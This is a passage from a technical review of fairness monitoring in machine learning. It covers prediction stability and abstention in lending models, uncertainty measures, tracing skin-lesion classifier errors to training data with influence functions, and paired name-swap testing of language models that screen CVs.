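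On the Adult census data ("Old Adult" in the paper), most people scored above 0.9, but predictions about men were less stable than those about women. Instability that mainly affects one group may itself be unfair, and comparing error rates can miss it.

Cooper and colleagues then compared error rates averaged over many models. For logistic models trained on the COMPAS data, the average false positive rates of white and non-white defendants differed by only 2.1 percentage points, although individual models had very different rates. They conclude that most standard datasets are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method (Old Adult is one of two exceptions), and that researchers who train only a few models may be reporting chance results. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes later work by Ganesh and colleagues that also traced much of the variation in group fairness to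 randomness in training.

The warning about small numbers of models is well supported. The claim about fairness is weaker, partly because averaging can hide unfair models. If 50 models favour group A by 10 points and 51 favour group B by 10, the average gap is close to zero, but a bank that deploys any one of them will treat one group worse. A runtime alarm about that model would be correct. To address this, Cooper and colleagues propose deploying all the models together and letting them vote.

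Cooper and colleagues' figures may also understate the gaps. For Old Adult, they report false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, used the same dataset and type of model and found rates of 38.8% and 44.8%. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data have high incomes. Multiplying Chen and colleagues' rates by these shares gives 12.0% and 4.9%, close to Cooper and colleagues' figures. Cooper and colleagues therefore seem to have reported false negatives as a share of everyone in the group, like Amsterdam's false positive share. By the usual definition, women have the higher false negative rate. If the COMPAS figures have the same problem, the gap of 2.1 points corresponds to about 8 points in the usual false positive rate.

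Cooper and colleagues also built an ensemble that abstains when a person's self-consistency is below 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) applied this kind of abstention to newer census income data. Abstaining on 11% of cases lowered the error rate from 22% to 19%, but narrowed the equalized odds gap only from 17 points to 16. An ordinary fairness method that sets separate cut-offs for each group reduced the gap to 8 points without abstaining, with an error rate of 23%. Rosenblatt and Witter describe their results as directly opposed to one of Cooper and colleagues' main claims.

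In Cooper and colleagues' experiments, abstention narrowed the gap in false negatives on Old Adult from 6.3 points to 4.1. It widened the gap in false positives on COMPAS from 2.1 points to 3.0, though that change was smaller than its margin of error. The experiments support retraining as a way to find unstable decisions, but not ignoring a gap because the model is unstable.

### How all the models can be wrong

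Self-consistency does not use the true outcome, so 101 models can agree about someone and all be mistaken. The self-employed woman whose chance of repaying the bank's model put at 55%, below the cut-off of 60%, could have received that estimate for at least four reasons:

| What lies behind the 55% | Self-consistency | What would improve the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5,500 of 10,000 similar borrowers repaid | 1 | Little, because the bank already knows the odds |
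| Five of nine similar borrowers repaid | About 0.53 | More records of people like her |
| Of 10,000 similar borrowers, half had a long-term client and 90% of them repaid; the others did not, and 20% of them repaid. The form doesn't ask about clients | 1 | A new question on the form |
| 8,250 of 10,000 similar people would have repaid, but loan officers labelled a third of those 8,250 as bad | 1 | Correct labels |

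In the second case, about 37% of resamples of nine borrowers contain at least six who repaid, so about 38 of the 101 models would approve her and 63 would reject her. In the other three cases, the share of good labels barely changes from one resample to the next, and every model rejects her.

Rejecting the first woman fits the bank's rule. The fourth has an 82.5% chance of repaying and should get the loan. Self-consistency is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish ordinary unpredictability from discrimination in the labels. It flags the second woman, but that doesn't rule out bias either, since the bank may have so few records of people like her because it used to turn them away.

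A high average self-consistency can even be a sign that the models share their mistakes. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) proves a lower limit for the average, given how often the models err. Suppose each of 101 models is wrong about roughly 30% of people. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about 30 models are wrong about each person, and self-consistency is 0.58. If all the models are wrong about the same people, self-consistency is 1. The models are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, the same 30% of people get the wrong decision whichever model the bank picks.

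### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

The woman's case is hard to diagnose because the bank has only one of her. For a whole group, Chen and colleagues split the error rate into three parts. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, here in its statistical sense, is the error that arises because the typical model differs from the best one. The typical model is the majority vote of models trained on many different samples. Variance is the error that arises because any single trained model differs from the typical one. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

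$$\left|(N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1)\right|$$

where $N$, $B$ and $V$ are each group's noise, bias and variance.

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 10% of group A and 22% of group B. In group A, noise accounts for 8 points, bias for 1 and variance for 1. In group B, noise accounts for 9, bias for 3 and variance for 10. Variance therefore accounts for 9 points of the 12-point gap, and the bank should collect more records of group B to reduce it. A gap in bias suggests that the model is too simple to fit both groups, so the bank should try a more flexible one. To close a gap in noise, the bank needs new features, since neither more records nor a better model would remove it.

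Variance can also help people whom the typical model wrongly rejects, because any model that gives them a different prediction is correct. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract variance for these people instead of adding it.

Resampling gives an estimate of variance, but noise and bias are hard to separate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues instead trained models on larger and larger samples and fitted each group's error rate to the curve

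$$\text{error}(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

The first term shrinks as the number of training records $n$ grows. The second, $\delta$, is the noise and bias that would remain with unlimited data.

On the Adult data, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 records to 10,000. With all the available training data, the gap was 6 points, and extrapolating the curves to unlimited data gave a gap of 4 points. More records of the same kind would therefore narrow this gap but hardly change the gap in false positive rates, which was about 8 points and was projected to stay there.

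Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups with unusually large gaps to find out which features might be missing. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that the single category for managers may hide differences in pay that matter more for women, and that finer job categories could help.

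They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% depending on ethnic group. Across all patients, white people made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error rate, so the number of records was not the only cause of the differences between groups.

Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis. This limits its use for detecting discrimination, because the "best possible model" is the one that best predicts the recorded labels. In the fourth row of the table above, that model rejects the woman too. The split would count the resulting errors as noise, and the bank might add questions to its form when it should correct its records.

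Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, measure how far fairness methods could still improve. They estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach with unlimited data and computing power while keeping the gaps between groups within a chosen limit. If that ceiling is 83% and the bank's own fair model reaches 80%, the 3-point shortfall is epistemic discrimination, which comes from choices made in developing the model. Aleatoric discrimination, which comes from the data, keeps the ceiling at 83%.

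On standard datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, the best existing fairness methods came close to the ceiling. When features were missing more often for one group than for another, the ceiling fell and the methods became much less effective. A bank would then gain more from filling the gaps in its records than from trying another fairness method. But the ceiling also depends on the recorded labels, so any discrimination in those labels affects it too.

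### Comparing uncertainty between groups

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, propose comparing the groups' average uncertainty as well as their error rates. They use a Bayesian neural network, which has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Each time they run it, they draw new weights and get a new estimate for the same person. If $M$ runs give the estimates $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with average $\bar{p}$, the uncertainty about that outcome has two parts:

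$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

If two runs put the woman's chance of repaying at 30% and 80%, the average is 55%, with epistemic uncertainty of 0.0625 and aleatoric uncertainty of 0.185. If both runs put it at 55%, the total uncertainty is still 0.2475, but all of it is aleatoric.

Kuzucu and colleagues then divide one group's average uncertainty by the other's. In an artificial dataset, their model was 95% accurate for both groups, but the aleatoric uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one group. In another, uncertainty was nearly equal for the two groups, but accuracy was 74% for one and 93% for the other. A monitor that tracked only uncertainty would have missed this accuracy gap.

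Ferrara describes high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the training data under-represents a subgroup. The COMPAS data doesn't fit this pattern. Kuzucu and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, although the data had 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants. It was also twice as high for men as for women, although men outnumbered women by more than four to one.

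They suggest that the measure may be picking up errors in the labels for Black defendants and for men, but they haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that the ratios partly reflect how close each group's estimates are to 50%. Both parts of the formula tend to be largest near 50%, because of the same S-shaped curve that distorts prediction sensitivity. In this data, 52% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants and 35% of women. If this explanation is right, the ratios would be weak evidence about the quality of the data.

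This network's error rates are also hard to reconcile with the claim that COMPAS is close to fair. Among people who did not reoffend, the network flagged 34% of Black defendants and 10% of white ones. Kuzucu and colleagues used a different type of model from Cooper and colleagues and compared only Black and white defendants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The choice of method can greatly change one person's uncertainty score. Rosenblatt and Witter varied the maximum depth of the decision trees, a technical setting that hardly affected accuracy, and recalculated everyone's self-consistency. For the worst-affected person in each of five datasets, the standard deviation of the score was between 0.21 and 0.26. That is close to the largest spread possible, since self-consistency can only vary between about 0.5 and 1. The models could be nearly unanimous about these people at one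 depth and evenly split at another.

Rosenblatt and Witter also criticise self-consistency because it doesn't measure how much outcomes vary. This objection is less serious, since Cooper and colleagues designed self-consistency to measure agreement between models. All 101 models can give the same correct estimate that 55% of 10,000 borrowers repay, even though each borrower's outcome is close to a coin toss. Rosenblatt and Witter's preferred measure, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, does measure that unpredictability. But it has the same value in all four rows of the table above, so it cannot show whether the bank needs more data, another feature or better labels.

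### Abstention can widen the gap

A bank that can't tell why a case is uncertain can still decline to decide it automatically. This works well on average. On Old Adult, the ensemble that required a self-consistency of 0.75 was wrong for 8% of the people it decided, compared with 17% for a single model. Among the people it declined to decide, the error rate would have been close to 40%.

The benefits may not reach everyone. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. It used five datasets of photos, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually predicts the right answer. In the X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who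 are the most likely to need treatment.

As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On one text dataset, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-scoring group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. When the task was to recognise hair colour in photos of celebrities, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group fell.

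Abstention lowers a group's accuracy when the model is confidently wrong about many of its members. Suppose a model is right about 40 of 100 people in group B. It is confident about 50 of the 100, and right about 15 of those 50. If it decides only those 50 cases, its accuracy in group B drops from 40% to 30%. In group A, the model is right about 90 of 100 people. It is confident about 75 of the 100, and right about 73 of those 75, so deciding only those cases raises its accuracy from 90% to 97%. Jones and colleagues prove that when confidence has a symmetric distribution of a common kind, abstention steadily improves accuracy if the model starts out right more than half the time, and steadily worsens it if not.

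Jones and colleagues also compared the models with a hypothetical rule that removes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but chooses them without regard to group. The worst group did worse under the real models than under this rule. But these results may exaggerate the danger for a bank, because they defined groups, such as patients with fluid and no tube, by true label as well as an attribute. A comparison of all men with all women would mix people for whom the clue works with people for whom it fails.

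One remedy is to make the model's accuracy more equal across groups before letting it abstain. When researchers trained new models to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, abstention improved accuracy for every group. The training data must record each person's group, but the model doesn't need that information afterwards.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) addresses small subgroups, where low confidence may mean only that there are few records. Its classifier uses evidence from the broader groups that contain them, rather than abstaining. For the woman with nine similar borrowers, a bank might look at self-employed people of all ages. She would get a quicker and steadier answer, but it would be right only if she resembles the larger group.

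A bank could also learn from uncertain cases. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) proposes making approval more likely when the model is uncertain, to find out who would repay. Simulated lenders who did this became fairer without being worse off overall. A real lender would have to bear the early defaults, and borrowers who defaulted would have worse credit records. The method also helps only where the problem is too little data. In the fourth row of the table, the models are certain, so the bank would never make the extra approvals that could reveal its mistake.

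### Who waits for a reviewer

Human review delays decisions, and an overall abstention rate doesn't show which group waits longer. Suppose a bank receives 4,750 applications from group A and 250 from group B, and sends 10% of group A's and 30% of group B's to a reviewer. The overall rate is 11%. If a review takes ten working days, applicants from group A wait one extra day on average and those from group B wait three. Someone who needs the money to keep a business open may have to withdraw, and the delay is then as harmful as a rejection.

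Cooper and colleagues found uneven abstention uncommon in their tests, and argue that it may be better than making more arbitrary and inaccurate decisions about one group. Jones and colleagues leave the harms of abstaining for future work. Whether Cooper and colleagues are right depends on the people who review the cases on which the model abstains. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) models a process that hides uncertain predictions from the reviewer. This prevents the reviewer from copying them, but leaves the applicant fully exposed to the reviewer's own biases.

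Models don't always abstain more often for some groups than for others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether pupils will answer a question correctly. The models abstained on about 20% of predictions overall, and the rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils who hadn't given their gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The paper doesn't classify this as unfair, because it attributes the difference to how hard each group's answers are to predict. That reasoning is less persuasive for loans, where a group may be hard to predict because the bank has neglected it.

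The paper suggests separate thresholds for each group if an operator wants equal abstention rates. A bank that set thresholds by race or sex would need to know each applicant's group, and it could treat two people with equally uncertain estimates differently. It would also have to either decide more uncertain cases in group B automatically or send more clear cases in group A to review.

Abstention can also be a way to discriminate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it doesn't want. A monitor that checks only automatic decisions would miss this. Suppose a bank decides all 100 applications from group A automatically and approves 60. Of 100 applications from group B, it sends 60 to reviewers, who approve none, and automatically approves 24 of the other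 40. The automatic approval rate is 60% in both groups, so the monitor finds demographic parity, but only 24% of group B gets a loan. To detect the difference, the monitor also needs the reviewers' decisions and has to count applications that are still waiting.

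## Image classifiers: tracing a prediction to skewed training data

Retraining can show that a decision depends on the training data, but not which records it depends on or whether those records are skewed. To test whether a monitor can detect skew, researchers need data whose skew they already know. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) created such data in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*. They trained neural networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using sets of images in which 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of the patients were women. All the training sets were the same size, and half of the lesions in each were malignant. The test set had equal numbers of men and women.

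The ordinary model did better for men when the training set was 0%, 5% or 25% female. It did better for women only when the set was 100% female, and did about equally well for both at the mixes in between. Overall AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so a monitor that tracked only overall performance would probably have missed the problem. Raumanns and colleagues show the gaps between the sexes only in charts, and they ran no significance tests because they had just five runs for each mix. An earlier version with fewer mixes, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), did include tests. In those, the ordinary model was significantly worse for women when men were in the majority, but showed no significant gap when the set was 50% or 75% female.

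When women made up 5% of the training data, the model performed worse for women than for men, but when men made up 5%, it performed about equally well for both sexes. The models performed best for patients aged 50 or under even when all five age groups were equally common in the training data. A monitor therefore cannot infer a performance gap from the number of training examples, or conclude from a gap that a group had too few examples.

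Skew may also have less effect in larger datasets. Raumanns and colleagues cite a study by Sies and others of a commercial skin-cancer classifier trained on over 150,000 images. The training data contained more men than women, but the classifier showed no significant difference between the sexes. Raumanns and colleagues' own models showed smaller gaps between men and women when tested on images from two other collections, so the same skewed model could set off an alarm in one clinic but not in another.

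### A group predictor can inherit the skew

One version of the model also predicted each patient's sex. Raumanns and colleagues evaluated these predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). A perfect predictor scores 0, one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25, and one that always assigns 100% probability to the wrong sex scores 1.

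| Women in the training data | AUC for predicting sex | Brier score for women | Brier score for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 0.959 | 0.001 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.730 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| 75% | 0.69 | 0.040 | 0.645 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.001 | 0.948 |

When women made up 5% of the training data, the predictor was almost certain that nearly everyone was a man. Its Brier score of 0.959 means that it misclassified at least 94% of the women.

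This is a problem for any monitor that uses a learned predictor in place of recorded groups. Suppose a clinic has 500 male and 500 female patients but no record of their sex. This predictor would put at most 27 of the women in the female group and count the rest as men. If the cancer model often failed for women, most of those failures would be counted in the men's results, and the female group would be too small for a reliable comparison.

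Prediction sensitivity would also work poorly. Its score shrinks when the group predictor is confident, and this predictor was confident about nearly everyone, including the women it misclassified.

Adjusting the probabilities is not enough to fix this. The training data had 19 men for every woman, so a clinic with equal numbers of men and women could multiply the predicted odds that a patient is a woman by 19. But if the predictor gave a woman a 2% chance of being female, this would raise the estimate only to 28%. Balanced training data helped more, although the predictor's Brier scores were then hardly better than if it had always predicted 50%. A separate predictor might do better, since this one shared most of its network with the cancer model.

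### Shortcuts

A model can also learn the wrong feature even when the dataset has plenty of examples of every group. In shortcut learning, the model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal connection to it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of markers that identify the hospital where a scan was taken.

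Suppose half of the training X-rays come from a specialist hospital where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and half from a general clinic where 10% do. If the specialist hospital stamps its X-rays with a marker, a model can be right 85% of the time by checking only for the marker. It would miss every case of pneumonia at the general clinic. If women were more likely than men to go to the general clinic, the model would miss pneumonia more often in women, even though the marker has nothing to do with sex.

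### Does uncertainty reveal the skew?

An image that contradicts a shortcut is unusual for the model, so the model's epistemic uncertainty about it should be higher. Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, using photos of ten kinds of object. They turned 95% of the photos grey for five kinds and 5% for the other five, which made colour a clue to the kind of object. The 5% of images that contradicted the clue made up 20% of the tenth of images with the highest uncertainty and less than 2% of the tenth with the lowest.

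Uncertainty therefore provides some information about the skew, but an alarm based on it would be imprecise. Out of 10,000 such images, 500 would contradict the clue. A monitor that flagged the 1,000 most uncertain images would catch 200 of those 500, along with 800 images that agree with the clue.

Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening*, repeated the test with pictures of the letters "s" and "t" and four clues. On a scale from 0 to 1, average uncertainty was 0.09 higher for pictures that contradicted the clue when the clue was image resolution, and 0.20 higher when it was greyscale.

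A shortcut can also leave uncertainty low. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained groups of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes, using training images coloured by class. They tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belonged to none of the classes. When at least 95% of the training images had the colour clue, the networks usually made confident but conflicting predictions, which counts as high epistemic uncertainty. When the clue was a single coloured pixel in every image, the predictions conflicted at first but converged as training continued, so epistemic uncertainty fell.

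The evidence from real medical images is weaker. In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021), Lu, Lemay and colleagues trained a model to rate breast density, using about 108,000 mammograms. They found no significant relationship between the model's uncertainty and the patient's race, although 81% of the patients were white. Asian patients made up less than 2% of the data, but the model's answers varied no more for them than for white patients.

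The type of scanner had a moderate effect. The model's answers varied most for the rarest scanners but least for another uncommon type, which produced 5% of the data. The model agreed with radiologists less often on images from that type than on images from the most common one, so its low uncertainty would have been falsely reassuring.

High uncertainty can also have causes unrelated to any protected group. In a dataset of celebrity faces, *Capsa* (2023) found the highest epistemic uncertainty for images with sunglasses, hats or coloured lighting. *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (2019) attributes high uncertainty about some faces to earlier training on photos of mostly white celebrities, but this explanation is an interpretation of examples rather than the result of a controlled test.

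A more direct check is to count similar training images. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be higher for skin tones with more training images. People with rare tones were at risk even if they belonged to a majority group, so counts for broad groups could miss them. However, a count does not show whether those images affected a particular prediction.

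### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The obvious way to find out whether an image affected a prediction is to remove it and retrain the model. With 50,000 training images, that would take 50,000 rounds of training. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. The influence of a training example $z$ on the model's loss for a new case $z_{\text{test}}$ is

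$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is about a case, and $\hat\theta$ denotes the model's trained parameters. The gradient $\nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$ describes how the loss on the training example $z$ would change if the parameters changed slightly, which determines the direction in which that example shifts them. $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss, and the higher it is in a given direction, the less a single example shifts the parameters that way. The other gradient converts this shift into a change in the loss for the new case. With $n$ training examples, removing $z$ changes that loss by about $-I/n$.

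Suppose a simple model is trained on ten lesions, four of them malignant, and gives every new lesion a 40% chance of being malignant. Its loss is half the squared error, so its loss on a new malignant lesion is $\frac{1}{2}(1-0.4)^2 = 0.18$. The curvature is 1, and the gradients are $0.4 - 1 = -0.6$ for the new lesion and $0.4 - 0 = 0.4$ for a benign training example. By the formula, removing one benign example should change the loss by $(-0.6)(0.4)/10 = -0.024$. In fact, the predicted chance would rise to 4/9 and the loss would fall by 0.026, which is close to the formula's result.

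Koh and Liang give a similar formula for the effect of changing a label. If one of the benign examples was really malignant, the formula estimates that correcting its label should lower the loss by 0.06, and the actual decrease is 0.055. A clinic could therefore estimate how much a suspected labelling error affected the prediction for one patient.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive influence means that the example increases the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

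The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is reasonable for logistic regression but not for a neural network. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is impractical for large models because the work grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so Koh and Liang use an approximation instead.

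### Faster and more accurate estimates

A later method, TRAK, replaces the curvature with a simpler quantity calculated from the gradients. It compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers and compares the new case's list with those of the training examples. It then averages the results over many models, typically 100, each trained on a random half of the data. Once these models are trained, tracing another prediction requires only one more gradient from each.

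Faster estimates may be inaccurate, though. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) list TRAK and Koh and Liang's method among those that often predict the effects of retraining neural networks poorly. Researchers usually test a method by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model each time, and correlating the predicted changes with the actual ones.

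On this test, *MAGIC* (2025) reached a correlation close to 1 with 1% of the data removed, while the other methods tested often scored below 0.4. It works backwards through every step of the original training run to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have affected the prediction. MAGIC therefore explains the specific model that a clinic uses, which is the relevant one for a patient with a wrong diagnosis, whereas TRAK describes the average of many models.

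MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each prediction, and each pass takes about as much computation as training the model. If training takes two hours, tracing 500 diagnoses would take about 1,000 hours. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues reduce the number of passes by tracing combinations of predictions and estimating the individual results from them. Their two methods, MAGE and SPELL, outperformed the alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. *GUILD* (2026) also uses MAGIC's exact tracing, to guide the collection of new training data for systems that learn by imitation.

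### Removing the examples that do harm

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, use influence to improve a model's accuracy for the groups it serves worst. They start with a set of test cases whose groups they know. For each group $g$, they calculate the model's average loss $\ell_g$ and use TRAK to estimate the average effect $\tau_{g,i}$ of each training example $i$, where a positive number means that the example helps. They then combine the effects into one score:

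$$A_i = \frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_{g,i}}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

Groups with a higher loss get more weight. If the loss is 1.2 for old women and 0.2 for old men, their weights are 73% and 27%. A photo with an effect of −0.3 on the women and +0.5 on the men then scores about −0.08, although the unweighted average is +0.1. D3M removes every example with a negative score and retrains the model.

Jain and colleagues tested D3M on three image datasets and one text dataset, each with a misleading correlation. In CelebA-Age, for example, most of the old people are men and most of the young people are women. The table compares D3M with a standard remedy, removing examples at random until all groups are the same size, by accuracy on the group with the least accurate predictions.

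| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading clue | Ordinary model | Equal group sizes | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | Whether a person is old or young | Sex | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
| CelebA-Blond | Whether a person is blond | Sex | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Waterbirds | Whether a bird is a land or water bird | Background | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "not" | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

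D3M did better on all four, and it doesn't need a group label for every training example. It removed about 10,000 of the 50,000 photos in CelebA-Age, whereas equalising the groups means removing 30,000. Average accuracy across the groups also rose, from 78% to 81%.

These results are good evidence that the removed examples were harmful as a set, because Jain and colleagues retrained the models and measured the improvement. They are weaker evidence about any single example or prediction, because TRAK's errors may partly cancel when D3M averages over a group but would not cancel for one patient. D3M also doesn't show why an example is harmful. Many of the photos in the worst-scoring categories had labelling errors, so correcting the labels might have been better than removing the photos.

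A version called Auto-D3M works without group labels. It looks for test cases that depend on different training examples from the rest and treats them as a group. In photos of tench, a type of fish, it separated those with a person from those without. Removing harmful training examples then raised accuracy for the group the classifier did worse on from 78% to 80%, compared with 87% when people had labelled the groups.

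### A monitor that adds up influence

A clinic could use the same estimates at run time. Suppose its model was trained on 95% men and misses a malignant lesion in a woman. The monitor could estimate how much each training image raised or lowered the model's score for "malignant", and add up the results by type of image:

| Type of training image | Number of images | Total effect on the "malignant" score |
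|---|---|---|
| Men, malignant | 2,100 | +0.9 |
| Men, benign | 2,100 | −1.6 |
| Women, malignant | 110 | +0.3 |
| Women, benign | 110 | −0.2 |

These invented totals suggest that the model missed the lesion because it relied on images of men, but relying on another group's data is not unfair in itself. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied one group's share of the data for a final round of training from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. A chest X-ray model worked equally well for older patients whether or not that data included any of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the data included none from that source. When either group was left out, all the influence from that round would have come from the other group, but only the skin-lesion model performed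 worse as a result.

Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the images internally before the final training. If it represents two groups similarly, what it learns from one also works for the other. If the representations are far apart, it needs examples of both groups. A monitor could measure this distance and treat heavy reliance on another group as a warning only when it is large.

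Missing examples are a harder problem because only examples in the training data have an influence. In the model that Raumanns and colleagues trained only on images of men, images of women would have a total influence of zero, even though their absence made the model worse for women. The total could also be zero if the training data included images of women but they had no effect or their effects cancelled out.

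In the table, each malignant image of a woman raised the score about six times as much as each malignant image of a man, so more images of women might have changed the result. The clinic would have to collect some and retrain the model to find out, because new images could differ from the 110 it already has.

Totals over many images are also less reliable than estimates for single images. In the example with ten lesions, the estimated effects of the six benign ones add up to a 0.144 drop in loss, but removing all six actually lowers it by 0.18. MAGIC's predictions likewise became less accurate when it removed 20% of the data. The total for men in the table covers 95% of the images, so it is weak evidence of how a model trained without them would behave.

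The monitor would be most useful for finding specific records to check. If a few training images labeled benign strongly lowered the woman's score, a dermatologist could re-examine them. If a label was wrong, the clinic could correct it, retrain the model and see whether the diagnosis changed. If it did, that would be direct evidence that the labeling error caused the missed diagnosis.

Exact tracing takes too much computation to run for every patient, but a clinic could reserve it for cases in which a less demanding monitor raises an alarm or a biopsy contradicts the model. The clinic could also trace many cases together because, as Chen, Golubovic and colleagues point out, one backward pass can measure the influence of every training image on a combination of predictions, such as the average loss for all the malignant lesions the model missed in women last month. A monthly check would take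 about as much computation as one extra round of training. But the clinic would need the original images and the exact training settings, and a company that sells a finished model may not share them.

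## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that rents a language model to read CVs usually has no access to its training data or internals, so it cannot trace a decision to particular training examples, as a clinic can with an image classifier it trained itself. The employer can still use paired testing, which means submitting the same CV under different names and comparing the decisions. Employers have legal reasons to do so. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a case against Workday, which sells AI screening software. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

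The method of changing an applicant's apparent group comes from field experiments on human employers. In the best-known one, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Like the AI Bias Firewall, a runtime monitor can run the model again on each real application, with "Emily" changed to "Lakisha" or "he" to "she". A CV has no single field for group, so the monitor has to change every sign of group it can find. The objections to changing someone's group while holding the rest fixed apply here too, but the test shows whether the name affected the decision.

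### Why one pair is not enough

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so they can give different answers to identical requests. Suppose a model would accept a borderline CV 60% of the time, whichever name is on it. If the monitor runs each version once, the two decisions will differ 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). About a quarter of pairs will look like discrimination against the Black applicant and another quarter like discrimination against the white applicant, although the name has no effect.

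In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much the shortlists from two recent OpenAI models vary between runs on the same CVs. They ran each model seven times on 572 unchanged CVs for 11 jobs and drew up a shortlist of five for each job. On average, 18% of the places on a shortlist changed between runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna. Changing the name or adding a line about the applicant's group altered the shortlists by about as much.

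Repeated runs can separate the effect of a name from chance, but the number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. The table uses Ul Haq and colleagues' prices, about 1 cent per call for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.08 cents for GPT-6 Luna. The first two rows assume a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the monitor looks for | Extra runs per applicant | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
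|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant accepted 60% of the time under one name and 40% under the other | About 200 | $0.16 | $1.93 |
| One applicant accepted 60% of the time under one name and 55% under the other | About 3,060 | $2.42 | $29.53 |
| An average gap across all applicants | 1 | Under $0.001 | $0.01 |

Made one after another, 200 calls to GPT-6.1 Sol would take about 23 minutes.

The last row is cheap because it pools the applicants. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 CVs once under each name, and the decision changes for 100 of them. If names have no effect, about half of those changes should favour each name. McNemar's test, which most of the hiring studies use, compares the two counts $b$ and $c$:

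$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

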